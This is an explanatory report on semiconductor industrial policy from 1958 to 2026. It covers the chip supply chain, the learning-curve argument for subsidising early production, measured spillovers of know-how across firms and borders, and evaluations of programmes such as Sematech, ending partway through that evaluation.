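# What past semiconductor industrial policy shows about the strategic value of controlling chip production

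## What governments have wanted from chip factories

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries a network of transistors, tiny switches that calculate and store data. Phones, cars, missiles and data centres all need chips, and few governments with an electronics industry have stayed out of chip making. Since the late 1950s, officials in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Europe and China have bought chips for their armed forces, paid for factories, taxed imports and blocked exports. Economists call such measures industrial policy, meaning government action intended to build up a chosen industry. Bown and Wang (2024), in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, describe what policymakers hope to gain as a "lasting first-mover advantage". It is hard to say whether anyone has gained it without first defining "controlling chip production", because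 chip making is a chain of separate industries and no country has all of them.

### How a chip gets made, and by whom

This history mostly concerns two kinds of chips. Logic chips do calculations, and Oxman (2026) called them the "brains" of a device in testimony to the US Congress. Memory chips store data and made up about 23% of world chip sales in 2022. Three firms, Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States, produce nearly all DRAM, the working memory of computers.

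Chipmaking starts with design, in which engineers use electronic design automation software to lay out the transistors and simulate how the finished circuit will behave. Cadence and Synopsys in the United States and Siemens EDA in Germany dominate the market for this software. Many designers also license ready-made circuit plans, especially from the British firm Arm.

The drawing then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines print the circuit onto the wafer with light, much as a darkroom prints a photograph, then etch it, add a layer and repeat. An advanced chip takes several thousand steps, according to Miller (2022) in *Rewire*. If every line shrinks by 30%, each transistor takes up about half its former area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so about twice as many fit. The industry names each generation of this technology, or process node, in nanometres,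 with smaller numbers for newer generations. Chips from the newest nodes are called leading-edge, and those from older nodes are called legacy chips.

Five companies dominate the supply of machines to fabs: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet printing machines needed for the most advanced chips. Building and equipping a leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion. After fabrication, workers and machines cut the wafer into separate chips, check them and encase them, a stage called assembly, testing and packaging. This stage needs more labour and earns less than fabrication, and American firms began moving it to Asia in the 1960s.

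Until the 1980s, chip companies usually designed and made their own chips, as Intel and Samsung still do. In 1987 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) opened as a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. This let "fabless" firms such as Nvidia, Qualcomm and Apple design chips without owning a factory. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fabless firms are now roughly 90% of all semiconductor companies and earn a third of the industry's revenue.

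*Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much of the industry's value each stage of the supply chain added in 2022. It was written for the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US industry's lobby.

| Stage | Share of the industry's value added | US share of that stage |
|---|---|---|
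| Design software and licensed circuit plans | 3% | 68% |
| Design of logic chips | 30% | 65% |
| Design of memory chips | 9% | 25% |
| Design of analog, power and optical chips | 17% | 41% |
| Manufacturing tools | 12% | 47% |
| Materials | 5% | 9% |
| Wafer fabrication | 19% | 10% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 6% | 3% |

Fabrication, the stage on which governments have spent most, accounts for less than a fifth of the value, though manufacturing's share depends on which stages are counted. *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2020), written for the same two organisations, attributed 45% to "manufacturing", close to the sum of the last four rows. The right-hand column also mixes two measures. It counts plants on American soil for fabrication and packaging, and companies with American headquarters for everything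 else.

### Four meanings of control

People mix these measures throughout the debate. A politician who promises to control chip production may mean any of four things, and a country can have one without the others.

Location means having fabs on a country's own soil, whoever owns them, while ownership means that the country's own firms run the fabs, wherever they are. Varas and colleagues report that foreign multinationals owned 75% of the chip capacity in China in 2020, so China had much more capacity on its soil than its own firms owned. American firms, by contrast, have fabs abroad. Intel has them in Ireland and Israel, and Micron in Japan, Singapore and Taiwan.

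People often count ownership across the whole chip business, which makes the United States look stronger in manufacturing than it is. LaRocca (2026), in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*, reports that US-based companies had 53.4% of world chip sales in 2025, their highest share since 1984. Yet only about a tenth of world manufacturing capacity was in the United States a few years earlier. Both figures can be right because much of the revenue goes to companies like Nvidia, which own no fabs and rely on a foundry in Taiwan.

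A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that so few suppliers control that they can cut others off. The United States found that it held one when it tried to stop the Chinese telecoms company Huawei from buying advanced chips. Its first rules failed because the fabs that made those chips were in Taiwan and South Korea, beyond the reach of American law. Officials then barred foreign fabs from using American tools to produce for Huawei. No leading fab could do without those tools, so the United States held a chokepoint without owning the fabs.

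The fourth and plainest meaning is access, or being sure of getting the chips, whoever makes them. Access took priority in January 2026, when President Trump put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips to encourage domestic production but exempted those bound for American data centres. Because of that exemption, processors worth $143.2 billion entered the country in the first half of the year with hardly any duty paid, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026).

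A government that pursues one kind of control over chip production can lose another. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has threatened Samsung and SK hynix with higher tariffs unless they build more in the United States. Solidigm, a subsidiary of SK hynix, has dropped a plan to spend about $45 billion on two memory plants in New York after struggling to get American permission to ship equipment to its factory in Dalian, China. If the permits were the reason, US controls on chip equipment kept two plants from being built in the United States.

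### The main programmes, 1958 to 2026

The dates and sums below come mostly from Bown and Wang, Goldberg and colleagues, Miller, and Varadarajan and colleagues. The 2025 figure is from Converge Digest's *U.S. Semi Industry Sets Sights on $701B Market with Historic Reinvestments*. Announced sums may differ from actual spending, and the Chinese figure is the least certain.

| Year | Government | Measure |
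|---|---|---|
| 1958 | United States | Defense Department funds about a quarter of the industry's research; missile and space programmes then buy most early chips |
| Mid-1970s | Taiwan | Public pilot plant, with technology from the American firm RCA |
| 1976–79 | Japan | Joint research project on very-large-scale integrated circuits (VLSI) |
| 1977–81 | South Korea | Five-year plan names semiconductors a strategic product |
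| 1986 | United States, Japan | Trade agreement limits Japanese chip exports |
| 1987 | Taiwan | $100 million towards TSMC's foundry |
| 1988 | United States | $100 million a year for five years to Sematech, a research consortium |
| 2014 | China | National investment fund, the "Big Fund", put at $47 billion |
| 2019 | United States | Limits on chip exports to China, aimed at Huawei |
| 2021 | South Korea, India, Japan | New support packages, the Korean one put at $72 billion |
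| 2022 | United States | CHIPS Act: $39 billion for factories and a 25% tax credit; in October, wide export controls on advanced chips and tools |
| 2023 | European Union | European Chips Act |
| 2025 | United States | Tax credit for fabs rises to 35% |
| 2026 | United States | 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, with data centres exempt |

Much of the American spending is a response to one statistic, that the United States' share of the world's chip manufacturing capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2020. The figures come from Varas and colleagues, whose sponsors were asking for subsidies at the time. They include every fab on American soil, even foreign-owned ones, but leave out very small plants and any that use wafers under eight inches across. Eight-inch wafers were still new in 1990, so the 37% may describe the newest part of the industry better than the whole. The Semiconductor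 Industry Association's *U.S. Needs Greater Semiconductor Manufacturing Incentives* (2020) applies the same two percentages to 300 mm (twelve-inch) wafers, but no fab was mass-producing chips on wafers of that size in 1990.

The US share of world chip capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to about 12% in 2020 because capacity grew faster elsewhere, not because American fabs closed. US capacity grew by 7.2% a year while world capacity grew by 11.4%, which is enough to account for the fall (37 × (1.072 / 1.114)³⁰ ≈ 12). Most of the drop came before 2000, when China's industry had barely started. The growth rates that Varas and colleagues give for the 1990s imply that the US share was about 20% by then.

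### What would count as success

Goldberg and colleagues recorded the stated aims, sometimes more than one per policy, of 58 semiconductor policies that 17 countries adopted between 2010 and 2022. Economic growth and development appeared in 38 policies, international competitiveness in 23, resilience in 10 and national security in 6. These aims suggest four ways to judge semiconductor policies.

Market share and technical rank are the easiest goals to measure. Market share is a country's portion of world sales or capacity, and technical rank is how many process nodes its best fab is ahead or behind. Politicians like these measures, but market share is a poor guide to profit and does not show what the rest of the country gains.

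Productivity across the wider economy is closer to what a finance ministry should care about. Fabs may raise it by training engineers and drawing in suppliers. Cheap chips also raise it, wherever they are made, so a policy that makes chips more expensive can undermine this goal. Varadarajan and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by the same two organisations that the global supply chain had kept chip prices 35% to 65% lower than fully localised supply chains would have.

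A country's military edge is relative, since it depends on whether its forces get better weapons than an enemy's and get them sooner. The Pentagon was once the chip industry's main customer. Its purchases now make up about 1% of the industry's revenue, according to Miller, so it relies mostly on technology that civilian buyers paid for. The United States long had a relative goal for its export policy too, which was to keep potential adversaries at least two generations behind in chip making.

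The last yardstick is protection or leverage in a crisis. A country has protection if its own factories can keep running when supply from abroad stops, and leverage if it can stop another country's factories. Domestic fabs help with protection as long as their tools and chemicals keep arriving, while leverage comes from controlling chokepoints in the supply chain. Worry about protection centres on Taiwan because, at the time of the count Bown and Wang cite, TSMC made 92% of the world's chips below ten nanometres and Samsung in South Korea made the other 8%.

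Ten years is a fairer test of a lasting lead than three or four. A new fab can take five years or more to come on line, so a shorter lead may show only that rivals are still building theirs. Ten years gives a competitor time to build twice. It also covers about five generations of technology, since by Moore's law the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The lead should also survive once the government's help has shrunk to what rivals get from their own governments, since otherwise it depends on extra support. This condition is not impossible to meet, as governments in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did step back when their industries matured. The ten-year cut-off is a judgement, and it suits the first two yardsticks better than the others, because protection must be available when a crisis comes and a military edge may matter for the length of one war.

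Bown and Wang's five lists of the ten largest chip firms by sales, spanning 1980 to 2020, show how quickly the leaders changed. Five of the ten were Japanese in 1990, two in 2010 and none in 2020. Only Intel and Texas Instruments appear in all five lists.

### Why rising output proves little

If chip output rises after a government subsidizes fabs, the subsidy may have caused the increase, but the firms might have built the fabs anyway, or demand might have been booming everywhere. The policy's effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the policy. Nobody can observe the counterfactual.

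The American case shows how hard it is to tell what subsidies caused. Many companies that expected CHIPS Act money began building long before the first award in December 2023. This could mean that they needed no subsidy, or that the promise of one worked, since they said openly that they were counting on it. Output would also probably have risen without subsidies because demand was growing so fast. World chip sales reached $795.6 billion in 2025, and an industry forecast that LaRocca cites puts them at $1.5 trillion in 2026, largely because of AI.

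Varadarajan and colleagues expect US capacity to grow by 203% between 2022 and 2032, but because other countries are building too, the US share of global capacity would rise only from 10% to 14%. They estimate that without government action it would have fallen to 8%. By that estimate the policy is worth six points of share, two of which come from the forecast decline. Two earlier forecasts by the SIA and its consultants, published in 2020, put the no-action share in 2030 at 9% and 10%. These differ from the 8% figure by only one or two points, but that is a sizable fraction of a six-point effect.

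State support for chipmakers is hard to compare across countries because researchers must decide what an industry without it would look like, and hardly any has existed. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, estimated support by comparing firms with a hypothetical free market. Goldberg and colleagues object that this method relies on the accounts of large listed companies and so misses firms that took public money and failed. Their own model infers a subsidy when a country's production costs are lower than other factors can explain. This can detect hidden support, though they concede that the result depends on the model's assumptions.

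Higher chip output shows what a subsidy bought, but it is not evidence that the subsidy was wise. Miller concludes that spending heavily on chip making sometimes works for a while, if success means more chips, but has never built a stable industry.

### Two rival views

Those who stress the location of fabs argue that a country dependent on foreign ones can lose its chip supply to a blockade, an earthquake or a rival's decree. According to Trump's January 2026 proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully makes only about 10% of those it needs. Proponents of this view also argue that skilled workers and suppliers gather where the fabs are, so a country that lets its fabs go will struggle to win them back.

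Those who emphasize using chips over making them reply that wealth and military power come from using chips throughout the economy and armed forces, and that imported chips serve this purpose as well as domestic ones as long as foreign suppliers keep selling them. On this view, a country that buys freely and adopts quickly can lead without making chips itself, and a subsidy that attracts fabs but makes chips more expensive may set it back.

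## Learning by doing: the theory of a lasting lead and what the measurements show

The economic case for paying chip makers to start early rests on learning by doing, the fall in unit cost that comes with accumulated production. Most of a new fab's first chips do not work, and fewer fail as engineers learn, largely by trial and error, to control temperature, timing and dust. According to Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, as much as 90% of early output can be faulty, against less than 10% once a maker has experience. A faulty chip costs as much to process as a good one, so a higher yield, the share of chips that work, means a lower cost per usable chip.

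Through learning by doing, a firm that has made more chips than its rivals can make them more cheaply, so a government that subsidizes early production may be buying an advantage that outlasts the subsidy. A short formula gives the size of that advantage and how fast it fades.

### The learning curve and a head start

The standard learning curve is

C(Q) = C(1)·Q^(−b)

where Q is cumulative output, meaning everything the firm has made so far, C(Q) is the cost of the latest unit, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling Q has the same effect anywhere on the curve:

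C(2Q) / C(Q) = (2Q)^(−b) / Q^(−b) = 2^(−b)

If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b = ln(1.25) / ln(2) ≈ 0.32. Economists usually quote the 20%, which they call the learning rate.

Suppose two firms make the same chip, and the first million chips cost either of them $100 each. One firm's government covers its early losses, so it makes eight million chips before the other starts production. Eight million is three doublings, and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, so the first firm's cost falls to $100 × 0.8³, or $51 per chip. From then on, both firms make chips at the same pace. In the table, outputs are in millions, and the last column assumes that know-how leaks, so each firm learns 30% as much from a rival's chip as from one of its own.

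| Follower's output so far | Leader's output so far | Follower's cost | Leader's cost | Leader's cost advantage | Advantage if 30% leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | $100 | $49 | 51% | 26% |
| 8 | 16 | $51 | $41 | 20% | 11% |
| 24 | 32 | $36 | $33 | 9% | 5% |
| 56 | 64 | $27 | $26 | 4% | 2% |

The leader is always eight million chips ahead, but eight million becomes a smaller and smaller share of the total. Once the follower has made a lot of chips, the leader's advantage is roughly b times the head start, divided by the number of chips the follower has made.

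The advantage can last if the leader uses it to win more customers. A firm's costs stay 20% below its rival's for as long as its cumulative output is twice as large. Catching up is also expensive. If the leader's cost sets the market price and none of its know-how reaches the follower, the follower loses about $177 million on its first eight million chips and is then still 20% behind on cost. Private investors might refuse to cover that loss, but a second government might agree to.

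A new process node can erase the whole lead. If nothing the firms learned on the old node helps with the new one, each firm's first million chips again cost $100 apiece.

A lead that a government has bought will therefore last only if most of the learning stays inside the firm or the country and carries over from one generation of chips to the next, and if other governments do not pay for head starts of their own.

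### Strategic trade theory

In a market with many small sellers, a subsidy to exporters mostly gives foreign customers a discount. Learning by doing changes this because the biggest producer has the lowest costs. Such an industry has room for only a few firms, which can charge more than their costs. A government might then gain by helping its own firms take profits that would otherwise go to foreign ones. This idea, called strategic trade theory, took shape during a period of alarm in the United States. Krugman (1984), in *The U.S. Response to Foreign Industrial Targeting*, wrote that it was almost an orthodoxy among American business and labour groups that foreign governments had badly damaged the country through unfair practices.

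A protected home market can work like a subsidy. Firms with captive customers can count on a certain sales volume, so they expect to move down the learning curve and can afford to charge less abroad.

In theory, a firm that keeps everything it learns already has a reason to pay for its own head start, because each chip it makes today lowers the cost of the chips it makes later. In the simplest version, a firm that can foresee a product's whole life acts from the first day as though its cost were already that of the last unit. Some firms did something like this without a subsidy. *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, 2025) quotes Morris Chang, who later founded TSMC, on running an integrated-circuit business in the late 1960s. His division cut its prices every quarter, even when the market did not demand it, and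 its market share kept growing. Goldberg and colleagues (2026) estimate that the median price of chips from Taiwan would have been about 9% higher between 2004 and 2019 if foundries had ignored the future benefit of current output.

If learning spreads between firms, each firm makes too few chips from society's point of view, because it ignores what other firms learn from its output. A subsidy can correct that, but the country paying for it keeps the gain only if the learning stays within its borders. The case for a national subsidy would therefore be strongest if know-how spread freely among a country's own firms but not abroad. Grossman and Helpman's survey of the theory of trade and technology also treats how far knowledge spreads as central.

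### A model of Japan's 16K memory chips

Baldwin and Krugman's 1986 working paper, *Market Access and International Competition*, applied the theory to the 16K memory chip, which stored about 16,000 bits and was the first chip Japan exported on a large scale. American firms complained that Japan's big electronics companies, which both made and bought chips, bought from one another and shut foreigners out. Baldwin and Krugman could not confirm this directly, but market shares suggested it. American firms had 88% of sales at home and 72% in third countries but only 13% in Japan, although chips cost little to ship. These shares were estimates based on sales of all integrated circuits.

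In the model, each firm chooses its capacity at the start of the chip's life and then sells whatever that capacity yields. The yield rises with the number of batches the firm itself has processed. Six identical American firms and three identical Japanese firms compete, representing the nine real firms with more than 5% of world output. Baldwin and Krugman took some numbers from other studies, such as how strongly buyers respond to price, and chose the rest so that the model reproduced the actual prices and market shares of 1978 to 1983. To reproduce the small American share of the Japanese market, they had to add a hidden barrier equivalent to a tariff of about 26%.

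Then they removed the barrier and solved the model again. This time no Japanese firm entered the market, and seven American firms supplied both countries, so in the model Japan's exports depended entirely on protection. At equal output, Japanese costs would have been only about 6% higher than American ones. But without a protected home market, a Japanese firm would have sold less, which would have raised its costs and reduced its sales further, until entering was not worthwhile.

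Protection also left Japan worse off. The average price in Japan was $1.47 a chip with the barrier and $1.37 without it. Welfare, defined here as buyers' gains plus producers' profits, was 5.5% lower in Japan than under free trade and 9.7% lower in the United States. A trade war in which both countries blocked imports also hurt both, because it left each with smaller producers that had higher costs.

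The welfare result depends on the assumption that every firm just broke even, which Baldwin and Krugman used to infer costs because they had no data on them. Under that assumption, Japan's protected industry made no profits to offset the higher prices that Japanese buyers paid. They also counted no benefits to the rest of the Japanese economy and treated each generation of chips in isolation. Japan went on to dominate the next generation, 64K, and if experience with 16K chips helped, the early loss could have been an investment.

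They also had doubts about the learning curve itself. With learning as steep as they assumed, ordinary competition would have left room for only about two firms, yet nine large ones took part. To account for nine, they had to assume that firms competed much less fiercely than in the standard model, where a few rivals each choose how much to produce. One explanation they considered was that yields improve with time as well as with volume. If so, a head start in volume is worth less, and protecting the home market would have mattered less than the model implies.

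### What memory chips showed, 1974–1992

Evidence on learning was poor when Baldwin and Krugman wrote. People in the industry usually cited a 28% fall in cost per doubling of cumulative output. Irwin and Klenow traced that number through a congressional report to a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 Commerce Department study, which had compared prices with output using data from a Morgan Stanley newsletter. Prices are a weak guide to costs because they also fall when new competitors squeeze profit margins. Baldwin and Krugman also entered the 28% as an exponent, b = 0.28, which gives a fall of only 18% per doubling. A 28% fall requires b ≈ 0.47.

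Irwin and Klenow used better data, the quarterly shipments of 32 firms across seven generations of DRAM, from the 4K chip to the 16M, between 1974 and 1992. They also lacked cost figures, so they inferred each firm's cost from the market price and the firm's market share, reasoning that in a market with few sellers, a firm with a larger share has a lower cost. They defined a firm's experience as its own cumulative output, plus one fraction of the output of other firms in its country and another fraction of the output of firms abroad, and estimated both fractions.

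The learning rate averaged 20%, the figure in the worked example above. On average, a chip made by another firm in the same country counted 0.28 as much toward a firm's learning as one of its own, and a chip made abroad counted 0.32 as much. So a firm learned more than three times as much from its own production as from an equal amount of someone else's. But the rest of the world usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so most of a typical firm's experience came from its rivals' production.

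The near equality of 0.28 and 0.32 weakens the case for industrial policy. In all eight of their data series, including two for the 16K chip, Irwin and Klenow rejected the hypothesis that learning stopped at the border. Common accounts at the time held that know-how spread inside countries, through engineers changing jobs in Silicon Valley or joint research organised by Japan's state telephone company. Irwin and Klenow concluded that a country that subsidises its own chip makers is partly paying for a benefit to the whole world.

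Another popular claim was that Japanese firms learned faster. One study of the 16K chip put Japanese yields at 39% by 1982, against 26% for American firms. Irwin and Klenow found no reliable difference in learning speed in seven of the eight series, and no sign that Japanese firms began with lower costs. They could not determine whether Japanese firms learned more from one another than firms elsewhere did, because those estimates were too imprecise.

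The results on carry-over between chip generations also gave little hope of a lasting lead. Experience with one generation meaningfully lowered costs in the next in only two cases out of seven, from 4K to 16K and from 256K to 1M. Consistent with this, seven firms began making 64K chips without having made the 16K version, while five that had made 16K chips dropped out. Since a generation lasted three to five years, Irwin and Klenow expected any gains from promoting the industry to be short-lived.

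These findings cover only memory chips. The industry's lobby had argued that making memory chips helped firms make every other kind more cheaply, but Irwin and Klenow tested only whether experience with one generation of memory chip helped firms make the next. Their estimates for single generations were also fragile. When they allowed costs to drift over time regardless of output, the learning rate fell from 18% to 1% for the 1M chip and rose from 19% to 32% for the 4M chip, though the average across generations hardly moved. I would not read much into any one generation, and Baldwin and Krugman's doubt about whether costs fall with time or with volume remains open.

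Production volume may be the wrong thing to subsidize. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work on yields and costs, not just to output. If that is right, subsidizing a firm to run more wafers achieves little unless the firm also assigns engineers to study what went wrong.

### What foundries showed, 2004–2019

Irwin and Klenow studied memory chips, which are nearly interchangeable between makers, in years when the foundry business had barely begun. Goldberg and colleagues did a similar study of foundries in the February 2026 version of their paper. They used 17,089 survey responses from fabless firms about what they had ordered, at what price and from which country. The sample covers about a fifth of the wafers that foundries made for fabless firms.

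The survey names the foundry's country but not the foundry, so Goldberg and colleagues treat each country as a single firm. This assumption fits Taiwan, where TSMC dominates, better than it fits the United States or Europe. It also prevents them from comparing how much learning spreads between firms within a country with how much spreads across borders, which was the most informative comparison in the memory-chip study.

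They estimated the learning rate in three steps:

| What a foundry can learn from | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| Its own output on the same node | 4.5% |
| Its own output on all nodes | 12.4% |
| Its own output on all nodes, and foreign output on the same node | 22.3% |

The rate jumps because of how latecomers set their prices. On the 90-nanometre node, Taiwan and Japan started with high prices that fell quickly. China entered later at a much lower price, which then fell slowly. That slow decline looks like weak learning if a foundry can learn only from its own wafers, but if a foundry can learn from others before it opens, the low starting price is itself a result of learning. Other latecomers on other nodes show the same pattern.

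In the full version, a wafer made abroad adds about a seventh as much to a foundry's experience as one it makes itself. Foreign foundries together have often made more than seven times as many wafers on a node as any single foundry, so here too a foundry probably gains more experience from foreign production than from its own.

The foundry results on carry-over support the idea of a lasting lead more than the memory results do. A wafer made on any other node counts for 0.18 of a wafer made on the node in question. In the worked example, a leader has made 64 million chips and a follower has made 8 million. If both started a new node with that carry-over, the leader's first million chips would cost 41% less than the follower's, compared with 49% less on the old node. Carry-over therefore preserves most of a large lead but does not enlarge a small one. If the follower had already made 56 million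 chips, the leader's first million on the new node would cost only 4% less.

The size of these estimates is unsettled. In slides from October 2025, Goldberg and colleagues put the learning rate at 44%, with a range of 21% to 60%, using the same survey. Four months later, their estimate was half as large. In both versions, the rate rose sharply once they allowed for learning from abroad. The paper's current abstract on the National Bureau of Economic Research website covers the measurement of policies and omits the learning estimates.

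Latecomers may instead be cheap because their governments subsidised the first years of production. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule this out for China. They point out that the explanation would have to hold for every latecomer, which is possible, given how many governments have paid for fabs.

### Subsidies as unexplained costs

Goldberg and colleagues use the same model to infer hidden subsidies. They estimate each country's costs from its prices, remove the part explained by wages, chip quality, process node, date and accumulated experience, and compare the remainder with Taiwan's. On this measure, costs between 2004 and 2019 were lower than Taiwan's by 6.8% in Japan, 6.6% in South Korea, 6.3% in China, 6.2% in Singapore, 4.9% in Europe and 4.3% in the United States. China does not stand out, which agrees with their separate count of announced policies.

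The subsidy estimate is whatever the other terms leave unexplained, so it would also include the effects of cheap electricity, good management or a weak currency if those terms missed them. The figures are averages over 15 years and all nodes, so they cannot reveal a burst of support at the start of a new node, when a subsidy should matter according to the theory. The measure also excludes research grants, because they do not lower the cost of the next wafer.

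Because Taiwan is the benchmark, the measure captures only how much more support a country gave than Taiwan did, and the OECD's study of chip subsidies listed Taiwan among the major supporters. If TSMC charged more than the model allows for because buyers had no alternative, Taiwan's costs would look too high and every other country would look subsidised.

Zhuo and Tiew, in *Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing*, use orders from 2004 to 2015 and data on individual fabs, and reach a different ranking from Goldberg and colleagues. They estimate that TSMC's production cost in Taiwan was 9.4% lower than it would have been in North America. The two results measure different things, because Goldberg and colleagues first remove wage differences, but treating a few percentage points of unexplained cost as a measured subsidy would still be rash.

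Zhuo and Tiew also asked what would have happened if TSMC had built Fab 14, one of its large Taiwanese fabs, in the United States. Building there would have cost $1.2 billion more, and grants covering the same share of the investment as the CHIPS Act's would have roughly offset that. TSMC would still have earned $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion less in profit over the period. Most of the loss came in the later years, when more foundries could make the same chips and low-cost demand had moved to Asia. Of the policies they tried, only American import tariffs made the American site more profitable, and they did not calculate what the tariffs would cost chip buyers.

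This result bears on the theory only indirectly. Costs in the model fall as a technology ages, and the paper reports no separate effect of a fab's own cumulative output, so an early start in America could not have built up the advantage that the learning curve predicts. The model does show that a one-off grant can pay for a fab's construction but leave the fab at a disadvantage once its technology is no longer new.

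### When rivals pay too

Governments have usually responded to a rival's subsidies. Goldberg and colleagues found that every successful latecomer they know of used aggressive industrial policy early on. Between 2010 and 2022, South Korea announced support worth about $51 for every $1,000 of its average annual GDP, and China about $42. Global Trade Alert, which tracks government measures that affect trade, reports that the share of American subsidy actions aimed at strategic sectors, including chips, rose from 33% in 2009–16 to 76% in 2020–22.

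If two governments pay for equal head starts, neither firm gains a cost lead over the other. The money need not be wasted, because both firms still move down the learning curve and chip buyers everywhere may pay less. Matching import barriers, by contrast, left both countries with higher prices in Baldwin and Krugman's simulation. Goldberg and colleagues raise the possibility that a subsidy race could make the world as a whole better off, and they plan to simulate one.

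### Know-how that crosses borders

Spillovers weaken the argument for domestic fabs in two ways. The country that pays for a fab also lowers its competitors' costs, and other countries can enter later with part of the learning already done, without having paid for it. Goldberg and colleagues cannot tell how the know-how spreads, but they suggest several routes, including engineers who change employers, joint ventures, licences, and customers who place orders with foundries in more than one country.

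Learning probably also spreads between chipmakers through tool makers. TSMC works closely with ASML to tune ASML's printing machines for each new node, and ASML can then use that experience when it sells machines to other foundries. In the 2010s Intel, Samsung and TSMC together took a 25% stake in ASML and helped pay for its research on extreme ultraviolet printing. ASML told investors that the results would be "available to every semiconductor manufacturer with no restrictions". On this account, a country can gain from learning at the frontier if its firms buy from, sell to or design for the leading fabs, wherever those fabs are.

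Location still matters. Some of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only to the plant where they developed it, and *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that this knowledge is lost when the process moves. Zhuo and Tiew estimate that having a foundry and its customer in the same region cuts production cost by about 8%. Both effects favour having a fab nearby, but neither gives one country a lead that grows over time.

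Goldberg and colleagues argue that national leads are possible despite spillovers, because cross-border learning is "neither automatic nor inevitable" and much of it depends on firms choosing to share. Firms can refuse to license a process or sell a tool, and governments can block them from doing so, for instance through export controls. They found no country other than the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. *What a Successful Industrial Policy Needs* (Goldberg 2024) uses this to explain why policy worked in Taiwan and South Korea and has worked less well in China, which had similar subsidies but poorer access to foreign know-how. That explanation comes from comparing a handful of countries, and the model does not test it.

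The model gives a rough idea of how unequal the effects of a cut-off would be. Chinese foundries made about 10% of the wafers in the survey and Taiwanese foundries made 56%. If cumulative output on a node were divided in the same way, and ignoring learning from other nodes, more than half of China's experience would come from abroad. China's costs would be about 34% higher if it had never had access to foreign learning, while Taiwan's would be less than 1% higher if it had never learned from China.

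This arithmetic overstates what a government could achieve by starting to withhold know-how now, because nobody can take back what Chinese engineers have already learned. It also assumes that every other country joins in, but a foundry cut off from one source of know-how can still learn from the rest. Within those limits, the measurements suggest that a lasting lead depends less on having fabs than on controlling which foundries can learn from the best ones.

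## Evaluations of subsidy programmes, from Sematech to the CHIPS Act

The most direct way to measure the effect of a subsidy is to compare the firms, industries or towns that received it with others that did not. If research spending grew by 10% at firms inside a programme and by 7% at firms outside it, the estimated effect is three percentage points, assuming both groups would otherwise have grown at the same pace. This is called a difference-in-differences estimate. The assumption is hard to defend for chips, because governments tend to help the largest firms or the ones in most trouble, which leaves few similar firms for comparison.

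### What Sematech did

In 1987 a Pentagon advisory board warned that the decline of American chip makers could become a security problem. That year and the next, 14 American companies, among them Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments and AT&T, formed a research consortium called Sematech, short for semiconductor manufacturing technology. Each paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and the Defense Department matched their dues with up to $100 million a year. The federal money came mainly through the department's research agency, DARPA, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025).

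Sematech bought new chipmaking machines, tested them at a site in Austin, Texas, and shared the results with its 14 member companies so that they did not each have to test the same machine. It did not design or sell chips. Just over half of its 400 technical staff were engineers on loan from members, who stayed for six to 30 months. Only American-owned firms could join, and in 1988 Sematech turned away the US subsidiary of a Japanese company.

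Sematech soon shifted its spending towards the companies that make chip-making machines, hoping to build a stronger American supplier base. It spent less than $30 million on projects with them in 1989, but about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991. At first, toolmakers that took Sematech's help could not sell the resulting machines to non-members for a year. Toolmakers and non-members objected strongly, and Sematech suspended the rule in late 1991, though members could still buy the machines six to nine months before anyone else. LSI Logic, Micron and Harris left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that Sematech had drifted from developing manufacturing processes to giving money to equipment companies.

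Sematech put $75 million into GCA, an American maker of the machines that print circuits on wafers, but GCA closed anyway. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this perhaps the consortium's biggest failure and concludes that Sematech never managed to create a supply chain made up only of American firms.

### What happened to members' research spending

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, describe two ways a consortium like Sematech might work. In the first, companies neglect research that would mostly help their competitors, and joining commits them to pay for it together. Members' research spending should then rise, by at most the 1% of sales that they pay in. A subsidy makes sense in this case because each company would rather let the others pay. In the second, the companies were already doing the research separately, and sharing it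 lets each of them learn as much while spending less. Research spending should then fall, and the companies would gain from the consortium without public money.

To see which account fitted better, Irwin and Klenow used financial data on 71 American firms from 1970 to 1993, including six of Sematech's 14 members. They related research spending, as a share of sales, to membership, allowing for the previous year's share, the firm's age, and fixed differences between firms and between years. Before 1988 members spent 10.5% of sales on research and other firms 7.4%. Afterwards members spent 11.4% and other firms 11.3%. In most versions of the calculation, membership lowered the share by between 1 and 1.8 percentage points. Taking 1.4 points as typical, Irwin and Klenow estimated that members cut their research spending by about $300 million a year.

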